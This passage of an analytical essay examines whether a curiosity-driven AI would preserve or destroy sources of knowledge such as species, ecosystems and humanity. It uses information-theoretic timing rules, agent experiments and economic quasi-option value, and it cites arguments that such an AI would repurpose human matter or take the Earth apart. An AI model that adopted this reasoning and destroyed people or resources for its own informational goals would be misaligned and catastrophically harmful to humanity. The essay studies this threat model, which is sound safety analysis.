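The ever-richer world that Sun and colleagues describe is an endless row of slot machines, where machine n has n possible outcomes with unknown odds. Under their prior, the expected information from the first pull is about 1.5 nats for a machine with 10 outcomes, 5.9 for one with 1,000, and 12.8 for one with a million. If a larger machine opened at every step, the information gained per step would rise forever.

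For an ideal agent, this works only if each new machine has odds that the agent could not have worked out from the earlier ones. A prior with finite entropy does not allow an endless supply of such unknowns. An agent with this kind of prior expects that, in the long run, most of a society's inventions will be either consequences of rules the agent has already learned or chance events, neither of which gives it any information.

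An agent with limited computing power, unlike an ideal one, can keep learning from the consequences of rules it already knows, as a chess program does. A society could therefore remain open-ended for a real machine even if an ideal one had nothing left to learn from it. But a source can meet the definition of open-endedness, by remaining novel and learnable, while producing something worth studying only once in a thousand years. An agent that steeply discounts the future would give that very little weight.

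### After the agent has understood

Schmidhuber expected machines to stay fascinated by people at least until the machines understood life and civilization. He did not say what would happen after that, and curiosity alone gives a machine no reason to stay interested in things once it understands them.

In a simple simulation, Aslanides observed an information-seeking agent lose interest once it had nothing left to learn. The agent had to find a hidden dispenser on a grid, and the dispenser's location was the only thing it didn't know. When it found the dispenser, the entropy of its beliefs fell to zero and every action became equally worthless to it. It then wandered aimlessly because it chose among equal actions at random.

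This agent had no reason to damage what it had studied or to be careful with it. If one of five equally worthless actions destroyed a source, and the agent chose at random at every step, the source would have an 11% chance of surviving ten steps. If the agent could gain any information by destroying the source or by putting its site to another use, it would destroy the source deliberately.

The agent can also lose interest in sources it has never seen. If it had no hypotheses about how cranes differ from one another, it would lose interest in the whole species at once, including the birds it had not seen.

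### Knowing that a source is exhausted

Defenders of the preservation argument can reply that an agent will rarely be certain it has learned everything. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can distinguish this from the hypothesis that they will stay green. An agent that considers every computable environment has infinitely many hypotheses like this, so its uncertainty never reaches zero.

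Leike notes that there is no limit to how much a single observation can change the value of what remains to be learned. That value can rise as well as fall, so a source that seems exhausted may become interesting again, but an agent that had already discarded it could no longer learn from it.

But the agent includes such possibilities in its expectations, and their weight declines. The probabilities of all the hypotheses on which emeralds change colour at some definite date add up to no more than 1, so the total probability of those with dates more than n steps away approaches zero as n grows. If the agent also gives some probability to emeralds never changing, it will become nearly certain of that after a long enough wait without a change.

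The decline can be slow. Suppose an agent has the last seed of an extinct plant and will gain 50 nats of information if the seed sprouts. The seed has some fixed chance of sprouting at each step, and the agent at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n steps without a sprout, the agent puts the chance for the next step at 1/(n + 2).

| Steps without a sprout | Chance of a sprout at the next step | Value of waiting for the 50 nats, at γ = 0.99 |
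|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.2 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.49 nats |

After 1,000 uneventful steps, the agent would still give up several nats of other information to keep the seed. After 10,000, half a nat would be enough to make it indifferent to keeping the seed. Doubt therefore protects a source for a long time from an agent that has little other use for it, but the protection shrinks roughly in proportion to the time spent waiting.

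An agent can also rely on doubt only up to a point. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's predictions for any plan of a fixed length converge on the truth with probability 1. If there is nothing more to learn from a source, an agent that explores as Inq does will eventually expect, correctly, to learn nothing more from it.

### Noise never runs out

An entropy-seeking agent cannot exhaust a random source. After it has heard a frog at the pond, it still can't predict whether the frogs will call the next night, so each night is worth 0.693 nats to it. At γ = 0.99, the calls are worth 69 nats in total, and the constant-flow inequality applies to them with no allowance for learning. The information-seeking agent, by contrast, expects nothing more from the pond once it has heard a frog there.

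Aslanides built an early experiment, "Hooked on Noise", to show the difference, and described it in his 2016 thesis. He and colleagues published related results in 2017. The agents moved around a maze on a 10-by-10 grid and could sense only whether the four adjacent tiles were walls. A tile next to the starting point produced random observations from a large set, so any particular observation was very improbable.

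Aslanides tested the information-seeking agent against two entropy-seeking agents. One valued an observation at −ln of its probability and the other at minus its probability. Both entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze normally. He had designed the maze to trap entropy-seeking agents, so the result confirms what the theory predicts but is little evidence of how often such traps occur.

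A separate comparison used a maze with one hidden dispenser and no noisy tile. The dispenser gave a reward on 75% of the steps an agent spent there. None of the three agents valued the reward, but its randomness could still attract them. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times with each of two sets of hypotheses. In the first, the agent knew the whole maze except for the dispenser's location. In the second, it had separate beliefs about every tile. The table gives the average share of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps.

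| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Separate beliefs about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Entropy-seeking, using minus the probability | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Entropy-seeking, using −ln of the probability | 65.9% | 72.7% |

In the first column, the information-seeking agent's advantage is modest because the results varied so much from run to run. Its prior covered 100 possible locations, so it could expect to learn at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. After finding the dispenser, it wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were the only thing they still could not predict.

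The gap in the second column is clearer, though part of it may come from the software. To plan ahead, each agent needed a maximum value for an observation. The −ln of a probability has no maximum, so the programmers had to choose one arbitrarily for the agent that used it.

Whether the information-seeking agent runs out of things to learn depends on its set of hypotheses, as its two scores show. With the first set, it had nothing more to learn once it found the dispenser. With the second, it learned nothing about the other tiles from finding the dispenser, so it kept exploring. It also kept learning from tiles it had already visited, because each tile was like a coin of unknown bias, and each further visit made its estimate of that bias slightly more precise.

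## What destruction reveals, and when an agent would choose it

An agent that has nearly finished learning from a source loses little by destroying it, so even a small one-time yield of knowledge from the destruction, D, can be enough for the agent to choose it. D may also be large, because destroying a source can answer some questions that watching it never would.

### Questions that watching cannot answer

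Suppose an agent thinks a rope is equally likely to have any of eight breaking loads, from one tonne to eight. The rope looks the same hanging on a wall whatever its breaking load, so the agent learns nothing about the load by watching it. If the agent adds weight until the rope snaps, the agent learns the breaking load and gains ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information. If the agent stops at four tonnes and the rope holds, the agent has ruled out half the possible loads and still has a rope, but it usually has to break the rope to learn the exact load.

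The inside of a thing can be just as inaccessible, depending on the agent's instruments. An agent that can X-ray a sealed jar may have little left to learn by smashing it.

An agent may have to remove a thing to find out what depends on it. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argue for protecting species on the grounds that removing any one can cause an ecosystem to break down, because each has evolved to play a unique part in it. The same fact gives an agent a reason to remove a species from a lake if it wants to know what the lake's ecosystem depends on. The agent might learn something from years when the species happened to be scarce, but whatever made it scarce may also have affected the rest of the lake.

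The agent gets this yield only once because the rope can't snap again. If the agent needs many steps to study the remains, D is the discounted total of everything it learns from them.

An agent with a batch of ropes can repeat the test, but it learns less about the batch each time, just as it learns less about a species from each further crane. Suppose its initial uncertainty about the average breaking load and the variation between ropes both have a variance of 1. The first break then gives 0.35 nats of information about the average, the tenth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.005. An agent interested only in the kind therefore gains much more from destroying the first specimen than the last.

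### The timing rule

Suppose D is fixed and the source's site has no other use, since freed resources would be a further reason to destroy. An agent that destroys the source now gets D. If it watches for one more step and then destroys the source, it gets g_t + γD. Watching first is better if

g_t > (1 − γ)D

The right side is what the agent loses by receiving D one step late. At γ = 0.99, delaying a one-time yield of 0.5 nats by one step loses 0.005 nats of value, so the agent keeps watching as long as it expects to learn more than that from the next observation.

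The same comparison works for longer delays. Watching for n steps and then destroying the source, compared with destroying it now, changes the total by

[g_t − (1 − γ)D] + γ[g_{t+1} − (1 − γ)D] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[g_{t+n−1} − (1 − γ)D]

If the flow only falls, then once one bracket is negative, all later ones are too. Waiting longer cannot make up for the loss, so the agent should destroy the source as soon as the flow drops below the threshold. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, proves that looking one step ahead is enough in any problem of this form with a last step. The result extends to problems without a last step if imposing a distant enough deadline barely changes the best achievable value. Geometric discounting ensures this for any flow with an upper limit.

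If the flow is 1/(2t), close to that of the coin of unknown bias after its first few flips, and D is 0.5 nats, the flow falls to the threshold at t = 1/(2(1 − γ)D). This is step 100 at γ = 0.99 and step 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The agent would destroy the source sooner if D were larger, near step 10 for a D of 5 nats at γ = 0.99.

The preservation inequality compares destroying the source now with keeping it forever. With D at 0.5 nats and γ at 0.99, it fails from about step 45, when all the remaining flows together are worth less than D. The agent still watches for about 55 more steps before destroying the source, because it can collect the best of those flows first and D afterwards.

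At the first step, watching and then destroying is worth 2.40 nats, and watching forever is worth 2.33. The agent gives up the source permanently to gain 0.07 nats, about 3% of the total.

### What patience changes

In this example, an agent that is ten times as patient waits ten times as long before destroying the source. But if γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step, as Sun and colleagues interpret it, the agent also lives ten times as long on average, so it is just as likely to survive long enough to destroy the source. Its chance of surviving to step 100 at γ = 0.99 is 37%, the same as its chance of surviving to step 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

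When the flow is 1/(2t), the agent's chance of surviving long enough to destroy the source is roughly e^(−1/(2D)), regardless of γ. This chance is about 90% if D is 5 nats and about 1 in 22,000 if D is 0.05 nats.

Other flows respond differently. The table shows when the agent would destroy each source if D is 0.5 nats, with the agent's chance of surviving until then in brackets. The first, third and fourth sources yield 0.193 nats at the first step.

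| How the flow changes | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves at every step | Step 7 (94%) | Step 10 (99%) |
| Falls as 1/(2t) | Step 100 (37%) | Step 1,000 (37%) |
| Falls as 1/√t | About step 1,490 (less than one in a million) | About step 149,000 (practically zero) |
| Stays constant | Never | Never |

A patient agent is slightly more dangerous to a source it soon understands, because it is more likely to survive long enough to finish studying it. But patience protects a source whose flow falls as 1/√t, as the flow from language seems to. The agent would eventually destroy this source too if it survived long enough, but it almost certainly won't. The reason to destroy a source disappears entirely only if its flow stays above the threshold permanently.

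### Flows that rise again

The one-step comparison can fail if the flow rises again. Suppose a brood of cicadas is underground and will teach the agent nothing until it emerges in ten years. Watching it emerge will yield 2 nats, and digging up the brood would yield 5 nats at any time. With steps of a year and γ at 0.99, waiting one year and then digging is worth 4.95 nats, which is less than the 5 nats from digging now, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would dig immediately. But waiting to watch the emergence and digging a year later is worth 6.29 nats.

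The remedy in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* is to compare stopping now with stopping at every later date. The chapter also shows that, provided a best plan exists, a one-step comparison can be wrong only when it favours stopping. The agent may then stop too soon. Short-sighted planning therefore endangers sources that are quiet for long periods, even if the agent's discount factor is high.

### No best moment

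With no discounting, γ is 1 and the threshold (1 − γ)D is zero. The agent loses nothing by postponing the destruction, so it prefers one more observation as long as it adds any knowledge.

Suppose the flow starts at 0.193 nats and halves at every step, and D is 0.5 nats. The agent gets 0.693 nats if it watches once and then destroys the source, and almost 0.886 if it watches ten times first. Each further delay brings the total closer to 0.886, but no plan reaches it. An agent that always waits never collects D and ends up with only 0.386 nats.

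Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives a similar example. An agent can collect a single reward, worth (k − 1)/k if it acts at step k. If it lives for m steps, it does best to act on the last one. The delay grows with m, and an agent with no last step never acts and gets nothing. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy". Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the philosopher John Pollock's 1983 version of the puzzle, in which a wine improves forever, so there is no best time to drink it.

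If the flow of information falls as 1/(2t), watching forever gives an infinite total with or without an extra half nat, so the agent can't rank the plans by their totals.

The source survives in these cases only because the agent keeps putting off destroying it, and a small change in the agent's goal is enough to end the delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999999, there is again a best moment to destroy the source, near step one million for a flow of 1/(2t) and a D of 0.5 nats. A designer also can't avoid the problem by defining the agent's choice as the limit as γ approaches 1. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that this limit has the same difficulties as no discounting.

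### When watching changes what destruction would reveal

The timing rule assumes that D stays the same while the agent watches. But an observation may answer part of the question that destruction would settle, or make the result of destruction easier to interpret. Let D_t be the one-time yield at step t. The agent should watch for at least one more step if

g_t + γE[D_{t+1}] > D_t

Here E is the average over what the agent might observe. If D never changes, this is the earlier rule.

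Sun and colleagues' result that information gains add up in expectation puts the rule in a more useful form. Watching and then destroying must teach as much in total as destroying first and then somehow learning what the observation would have shown, provided the source itself does not change in the meantime. Let s_t be what the observation would still teach an agent that already knew the result of destruction. Then g_t + E[D_{t+1}] = D_t + s_t, and the agent should keep watching if

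s_t > (1 − γ)E[D_{t+1}]

The agent's reason to preserve a source therefore depends on what it can learn by watching the source and in no other way. The agent may still destroy a source that produces a large flow of information if destruction would reveal the same things sooner.

The pond is an extreme case if draining it would expose every frog. On the first night, D is 0.693 nats and the flow is 0.216, about 31 times the threshold that the fixed-D rule would set at γ = 0.99. But listening can teach the agent nothing that draining would not, so s_t is zero. One night of listening lowers D to 0.477 nats on average, and listening for that night and then draining is worth 0.688 nats. Draining on the first night is worth 0.693, about 0.013 more than the 0.680 from listening forever, so the agent drains the pond immediately.

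Destruction can also become more informative once the agent has a baseline. Suppose half of all rock pools with snails are bare and half are green with algae, and the agent attributes this split to chance under all its hypotheses. It thinks it equally likely that the snails keep the algae down in the bare pools or that they make no difference. Removing the snails would turn a bare pool green if they were keeping the algae down, but a green pool would stay green under either hypothesis.

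If the agent removes the snails without first looking at the pool, a green pool afterwards is ambiguous, because it may have been green all along. The removal is then worth 0.216 nats. If the agent looks first, it learns nothing from the look itself, but it can interpret what happens next. Removing the snails then settles the question and yields 0.693 nats if the pool is bare, but yields nothing if it is green. Looking first therefore raises the average D to 0.347 nats, so the agent does it. It then removes the snails if the pool is bare, and has no reason to touch them if the pool is green.

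Better instruments can also raise D. If the agent learns nothing from watching in the meantime, waiting for them is worthwhile only while D grows by more than a fraction 1/γ − 1 per step, or about 1% at γ = 0.99.

### A mouse's brain, recorded and then sliced

In 1979, Francis Crick said it would be impossible to get the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project came close with a single mouse. The researchers recorded activity in the living brain before cutting it up (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*).

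A team at Baylor College of Medicine made 14 scans of the mouse's visual cortex when it was 75 to 81 days old. During each scan, the mouse watched about 84 minutes of video, including film clips, sports footage and artificial patterns. The scans recorded the activity of an estimated 75,909 neurons.

The team then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where researchers removed the tissue and cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and staff supervised the machine around the clock so they could stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph 26,652 of the slices. Software then used the pictures to reconstruct more than 200,000 cells and detect 524 million synapses, the connections between neurons.

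The recordings made the destructive step more informative, as the look at the rock pool did. Slices can show which neurons are connected, but not how those neurons responded when the mouse saw a particular film. The researchers matched cells in the slices to cells in the recordings, which let them test whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Bae and colleagues report that this "like-to-like" pattern holds across cortical layers and visual areas. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* presents the test in full.

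To prepare for the match, the researchers injected the living mouse with a dye on the last day of scanning. The dye made its blood vessels visible, which gave the researchers landmarks they could find again in the slices. Experts later used 2,934 landmarks to line up the two sets of images, then matched 15,439 neurons by hand.

Some of the information in the slices may also have been present in the recordings. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model trained on the mouse's recorded responses to videos. Researchers used it to predict structural properties of the mouse's neurons. To the extent that such predictions succeed, an ideal agent with the right hypotheses would already have learned part of the anatomy from the living brain, and would have learned less from the slices.

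A model of this kind can also replace some of the observations that the mouse's death made impossible. The wiring study used one to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to images the mouse never saw. But the model can't show how the mouse's brain would have changed with age.

The slices came from a single mouse and could be made only once, but the researchers needed years to extract information from the images. By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections to the reconstruction, and the work was continuing. An ideal agent could extract everything from the images immediately.

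The project clearly follows the order that the timing rule recommends, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do with something irreplaceable. Neuroscientists could learn from other mice nearly everything they might still have learned about mouse brains from this one, so they gave up little information by destroying it.

### Irreversible choices in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1974, when Claude Henry and, independently, Arrow and Fisher asked how the prospect of learning more should affect an irreversible decision. In their standard case, an owner can develop a wilderness now or later but can't restore it. If the owner will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, that is an additional reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, called this extra value of preservation "quasi-option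 value". The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that information is worth less to someone who can no longer act on it. The prospect of research on tropical forests is therefore a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may find them less valuable than people believe. This holds only if the research could find them either more or less valuable.

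Suppose an owner can develop a valley in either of two periods, and a dollar counts the same in either period. Development in the first period brings in $10 million during that period. In the second period, a developed valley is equally likely to bring in $60 million or to cause $40 million in environmental damage, regardless of when it was developed. The owner can also develop a tenth of the valley first, for a tenth of the gains and losses, and decide about the rest later.

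| Choice in the first period | The owner learns nothing in time | Time reveals the outcome | Only development reveals the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop everything | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Develop a tenth | $11 million | $29 million | $29 million |
| Develop nothing | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |

An owner who expects to learn nothing should develop the whole valley immediately. If the answer will arrive by itself, the owner should wait and develop the valley only in the good case, which yields an average of $30 million (half of $60 million). Learning raises the value of leaving the valley alone from $10 million to $30 million, so the quasi-option value is $20 million.

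The owner's best result improves by only $10 million, from $20 million to $30 million. Fisher and Krutilla show that quasi-option value is never smaller than this improvement. It can be larger because it measures what learning is worth to an owner who has already decided to wait.

A positive quasi-option value doesn't always make waiting the best choice. If development in the first period brought in $25 million instead of $10 million, developing everything at once would be worth $35 million and waiting would be worth $30 million. Arrow and Fisher stressed that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but does not rule the action out.

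The last column of the table shows what changes when the irreversible act produces the information. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and the economist A. M. Freeman raised this case separately. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call it dependent learning, unlike the independent learning that Arrow and Fisher had assumed. They agree that it strengthens the case for some development, because the owner can't get the information without developing.

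The amount of development still matters. In the example, developing a tenth of the valley is enough to reveal the answer, and the owner's best choice is to develop that tenth and preserve the rest until the answer is known. The owner would develop more than this if there were no prospect of learning. If the owner had to develop the whole valley to get the answer, the answer would be worthless to them because they would have no decision left to make.

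Fisher and Hanemann accept that oil exploration is a case of dependent learning, since a company may have to drill to find out whether a field off the California coast holds enough oil. But they think the main uncertainty in most such decisions is about environmental damage or the benefits of preservation, and that people usually resolve it by research that doesn't require development, such as studying whether a region's plants have medicinal uses. The abstract of the published version, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), describes the finding that quasi-option value is positive as "surprisingly robust".

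### When information is the goal

Unlike the owner of the valley, a knowledge-seeking agent wants information even when there is no decision left to make, and this changes each part of the economists' result.

Suppose such an agent controls the valley and wants to know only which of the two outcomes development would have. Learning the answer gives the agent ln 2, or 0.693, nats of information. If the answer will arrive with time whether or not the agent develops the valley, Arrow and Fisher's argument for the owner to preserve it does not apply to the agent. The agent has a reason to preserve the valley only if it must do so to learn the answer, as when it has to study the plants where they grow.

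The owner and the agent differ most when only total destruction gives the answer. Suppose the bad outcome would cost $90 million, so that developing the whole valley would lose $5 million on average. The owner would leave the valley alone, because the answer would come too late to be useful. The agent would develop all of it, because it would gain the same 0.693 nats and values neither the money nor the valley for its own sake. If developing a tenth gave the whole answer, the agent would have no reason to destroy the rest.

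Fisher and Hanemann call the choice between dependent and independent learning an empirical question to settle case by case. The answer affects how much of the valley the owner should risk, but for the agent it can determine whether the valley survives at all. Fisher and Hanemann also observe that research usually leaves the land intact, which is reassuring only if such research can answer the agent's questions.

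A knowledge-seeker has something like quasi-option value when it must choose between destructive tests. Suppose a sealed jar is equally likely to hold a scroll or seeds. One test suits scrolls and the other suits seeds, and either test uses up the contents. Either test would reveal what was in the jar, for 0.693 nats, but only the right one would yield another 2 nats. If the agent picks a test blindly, it expects 1.69 nats. If it first spends a step on an X-ray that identifies the contents, it expects 0.693 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.67 nats with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so delaying the destructive test is worth 0.98 nats.

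The owner who waits preserves the valley for good if the news is bad, but the agent that X-rays the jar destroys the contents whatever it finds, just one step later than it otherwise would have. Waiting saves a source from such an agent only if the agent could find out that it would learn nothing by destroying the source, as happened with the snails in the green pool.

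## Other uses for the resources a source occupies

A source takes up matter, energy and space that a knowledge-seeking agent could turn into something else to learn from. The timing rule doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a source's site has no other use. Critics of the preservation argument press this objection harder than any other, because it applies even if people, reefs and cranes are as interesting as the argument's defenders think.

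### Better options

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for If Anyone Builds It that even if an AI wanted interesting things and found humans interesting, there would be far more interesting uses for the matter and energy that humans take up. An AI that wanted minds to study could build some, and the most fascinating ones would almost never be human. They add on the site's page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that designed minds could be more varied than people and need much less energy. In their view, humans would survive only if keeping them were the best way for the AI to satisfy one of its preferences.

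If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* applies the same reasoning to Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI. It argues that such an AI would be lethal because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. This objection treats people as researchers, whereas in the preservation argument they are subjects of research, like the cranes that ornithologists keep.

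A version in the comments on *AI Needs Us?* does apply to objects of study. One commenter, who had suggested that an AI might turn people into computers for calculating pi, complained that the essay argues that people are worth studying, but not that they are worth more than whatever else the agent could do with their atoms. An information-seeking agent would have little reason to calculate pi, since the digits follow from rules it already knows, but the complaint still applies to other uses of those atoms.

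Another commenter puts humanity in the same class as the rocks and planets Musk had contrasted it with. All of them happened to come into existence, and nobody optimized them for being interesting. The commenter argues that, for almost any purpose, a superintelligence could create something better than anything it finds. A reader of *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* similarly asks how likely it is that a flourishing human society is the very best way to arrange molecules to produce surprises.

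In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander offers sentient lizard-people as an example of something a curious AI might rather study than humans. He suspects that even if they were less interesting at first, they would become appealing after the AI had studied human flourishing for a thousand years. He points out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats, seen what happened, and gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. He expects a maximally curious AI to eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

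For an ideal information-seeking agent, the accelerator is a more serious rival use of the resources than the lizard-people. An agent that has designed every cell of the lizard-people, and can work out everything that follows from the design, already knows how they will behave, apart from chance events that it doesn't value. It would learn from them only where its theories of biology or of minds were uncertain. An accelerator would test laws of physics that the agent doesn't yet know.

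### The rival yield in the timing rule

Suppose for now that the rival yield r, the information per step from the best other use of the source's resources, never changes. An agent that watches for one more step before destroying the source gains g_t, but it receives D a step late and misses one step of r. Watching is therefore better if

g_t > (1 − γ)D + γr

For a patient agent, γr is practically the same as r, so the condition is close to

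g_t > (1 − γ)D + r

As γ approaches 1, the first term on the right falls towards zero, because a patient agent loses little by getting D late. The second term remains, because postponing the rival use by a step loses a step's worth of information however patient the agent is.

With a flow of 1/(2t), D at 0.5 nats and γ at 0.999, the agent destroys the source at step 1,000 if the site has no other use. If another use would yield 0.01 nats per step, the threshold rises from 0.0005 to 0.0105 nats and the agent destroys the source at about step 48. A higher γ could delay this only until step 50, when the flow falls to the 0.01 nats that the other use would yield.

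A rival use that yields 0.01 nats per step provides much less per step than the source's first observations, but it continues indefinitely. At γ = 0.999, its discounted total is about 10 nats, compared with about 3.5 for everything the source will ever yield. The agent still watches the source for 47 steps, because each of those observations is worth more than a step of the rival use.

The table shows the effect on the four kinds of source, again with D at 0.5 nats and γ at 0.999. The agent's chance of surviving until it destroys the source is in brackets.

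| How the flow changes | No rival use | Rival use worth 0.01 nats per step |
|---|---|---|
| Halves at every step | Step 10 (99%) | Step 6 (99%) |
| Falls as 1/(2t) | Step 1,000 (37%) | Step 48 (95%) |
| Falls as 1/√t | About step 149,000 (practically zero) | About step 340 (71%) |
| Stays constant at 0.193 nats | Never | Never |

The third row matters most for people because the flow from language seems to fall in this way. If the source's resources had a rival use, a patient agent would probably survive long enough to destroy such a source. Even the constant source is safe only while r stays below its flow. If r were 0.2 nats per step, the agent would destroy it immediately.

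Greater patience also no longer protects the source in the second row. Without a rival, the agent's chance of living long enough to destroy it was 37% whatever the value of γ. With a rival yield of 0.01 nats, that chance is 71% at γ = 0.99, 95% at 0.999 and 99.5% at 0.9999, because a higher γ lengthens the agent's life but hardly changes the date of destruction.

### Rivals that run out

These results depend on r staying constant, which is a strong assumption. The agent exhausts most sources, and whatever it replaces a source with is also a source, so it can be exhausted too. If r is constant, the agent can always move the resources to a new question that yields as much information as the last. An agent whose prior has finite entropy can't expect that to continue forever.

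Suppose instead that the site has only one other use, whose flow also falls as 1/(2t), counting from the step after the agent destroys the original source. At γ = 0.999, this second source is worth about 3.5 nats at the moment of the switch. The agent can add this to D, for a one-time yield of about 4 nats, and the original timing rule then puts the destruction near step 126 instead of step 48. A more patient agent again waits longer, until about step 67,000 at γ = 0.999999.

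The yield could also rise if the agent got better at inventing experiments. At 0.02 nats per step, the agent would destroy the source at about step 25. Because the agent may keep finding new uses for the source's resources, a defender of preservation has to show that the source will stay more informative than any of those uses, and not only that it will stay informative for a long time.

An agent can't be certain which source will yield more knowledge. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, studied how well past discoveries predict future ones when an observer looks for ever shorter descriptions of some data. They prove that, under two standard priors, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each bit of complexity the observer's models have gained since the last one. They conclude that, all else being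 equal, the most promising thing to study is the one that most recently yielded progress. An agent that followed this advice would tend to move resources away from an old source that had stopped yielding discoveries, much as Alexander imagines.

### Data with a hidden seed

Yudkowsky raised a more specific rival use for the resources in 2009, in the questions after a talk by Schmidhuber at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. The talk's title presented "compression progress" as the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that data are interesting to an observer with limited computing power while the observer is finding better ways to compress them. For example, a law of planetary motion lets an astronomer replace a long table of positions with a short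 formula.

The measure compares two ways of storing the same record of everything the agent has observed:

compression progress = (length of the record under the old program) − (length of the same record under the new program)

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also count the length of the program, which measures of information gain usually leave out. An agent gains nothing from pure noise, because no program can shorten it.

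*Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts Yudkowsky's objection that an agent could build devices that produce complicated data from a simple seed and then reveal the seed. The seed is a short string of random bits, which a pseudorandom generator stretches into a long sequence that looks random. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Schmidhuber's agent would get more of what it wants from science and art than from static on a screen. But the devices could supply simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster than living humans could.

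Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. The agent knows how the generator works but not the seed. It can't try all 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so it has to store the output in full. When the device reveals the seed, the agent can replace the million bits with 128 and count almost a million bits of progress. But its record is now 128 bits longer than before it switched the device on, and those bits are all it has learned. The measure counts the bits removed from the record without subtracting the bits the agent added first.

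In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, the Google researcher Moshe Looks credits a version of this objection to Steve Rayhawk and works out when it succeeds. It fails if running time isn't penalized, because the agent can store a short stretch of the output together with a program that tries every seed until one matches, so it gains nothing from seeing the seed. If running time is penalized slightly, as in a prior that Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, Looks puts the gain at no more than the logarithm of the seed's length. Counting the stored stretch as well would raise the gain to about the length of the seed, still far short of a million bits.

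But as Looks says, Schmidhuber meant the principle for agents that lack the resources for such searches, and the objection works against them. Looks suggests weighting the data so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not pseudorandom numbers. This would remove the loophole, but the agent would then care about what its designer chose, not just compression.

An entropy-seeking agent with limited computing power would find the million bits as surprising as real noise, whether or not the device ever revealed the seed. An ideal entropy-seeker would work out the seed from the early output and could predict the rest, so the device would give it only 128 bits, or 89 nats, compared with 693,000 nats from a million flips of a fair coin. For this agent, a source of plain noise is a better alternative to humanity than Yudkowsky's device, and simpler to build.

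The information-seeking agent, by contrast, gains nothing extra by stretching the seed into a million bits. If every hypothesis treats the seed as a chance event, the seed is noise to the agent, which gains nothing by learning it. If different hypotheses specify different seeds, the agent gains 128 bits, the same as it would by reading the seed directly. The agent also can't gain by confusing itself first, because expected gains add up.

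A machine that produced a fresh 128-bit secret at every step would be an excellent source for an agent that treated each secret as a separate fact about the world. The same agent would never run out of things to learn from a fair coin, while an agent with a finite-entropy prior would eventually lose interest in both the machine and the coin. So the seed objection defeats compression progress as Schmidhuber intended it, isn't needed against entropy-seeking, and works against information-seeking only for certain priors.

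Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some "curiosity-superstimulus" that people would find very boring. For an information-seeking agent, it could be pebbles. Suppose the agent is unsure which side of a line each of 1,000 pebbles lies on, and its hypotheses treat every pebble separately. Surveying the beach is then worth 693 nats, and the agent has no reason to prefer 693 nats about people.

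### Complexity made to order

Defenders of preservation can reply that an agent cannot manufacture what it wants to learn. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* makes this argument about simulations. When a reader proposed replacing people with a carefully designed chaotic mechanism, the author answered that learning the patterns of nature is worth more than learning those of a computer game.

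The reply is sound for an ideal information-seeking agent, because such an agent would learn as little from a mechanism it had designed as from the lizard-people.

An agent with limited computing power can generate some complexity on demand, as the chess program did, but how much is uncertain. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the learnable structure in some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They note that this is very modest compared with the power-law growth they see in some natural data. But their proof sets only a minimum, and the learnable structure in artificial data may grow much faster.

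Experience with language models gives the reply some support. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that a model deteriorates if its developers naively train it on its own output, though filtering the output can allow learning to continue. They consider it an open problem to design a system that keeps generating material worth learning from. A superintelligence might solve it. The agent most likely to replace nature with its own inventions would then be one clever enough to design rich data but not powerful enough to see everything the design implies.

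None of this is a reason to preserve a source when its resources could be used to study natural complexity somewhere else. For example, a telescope in a drained lake basin would collect information about stars, which are as natural as the lake was.

### Sources found nowhere else

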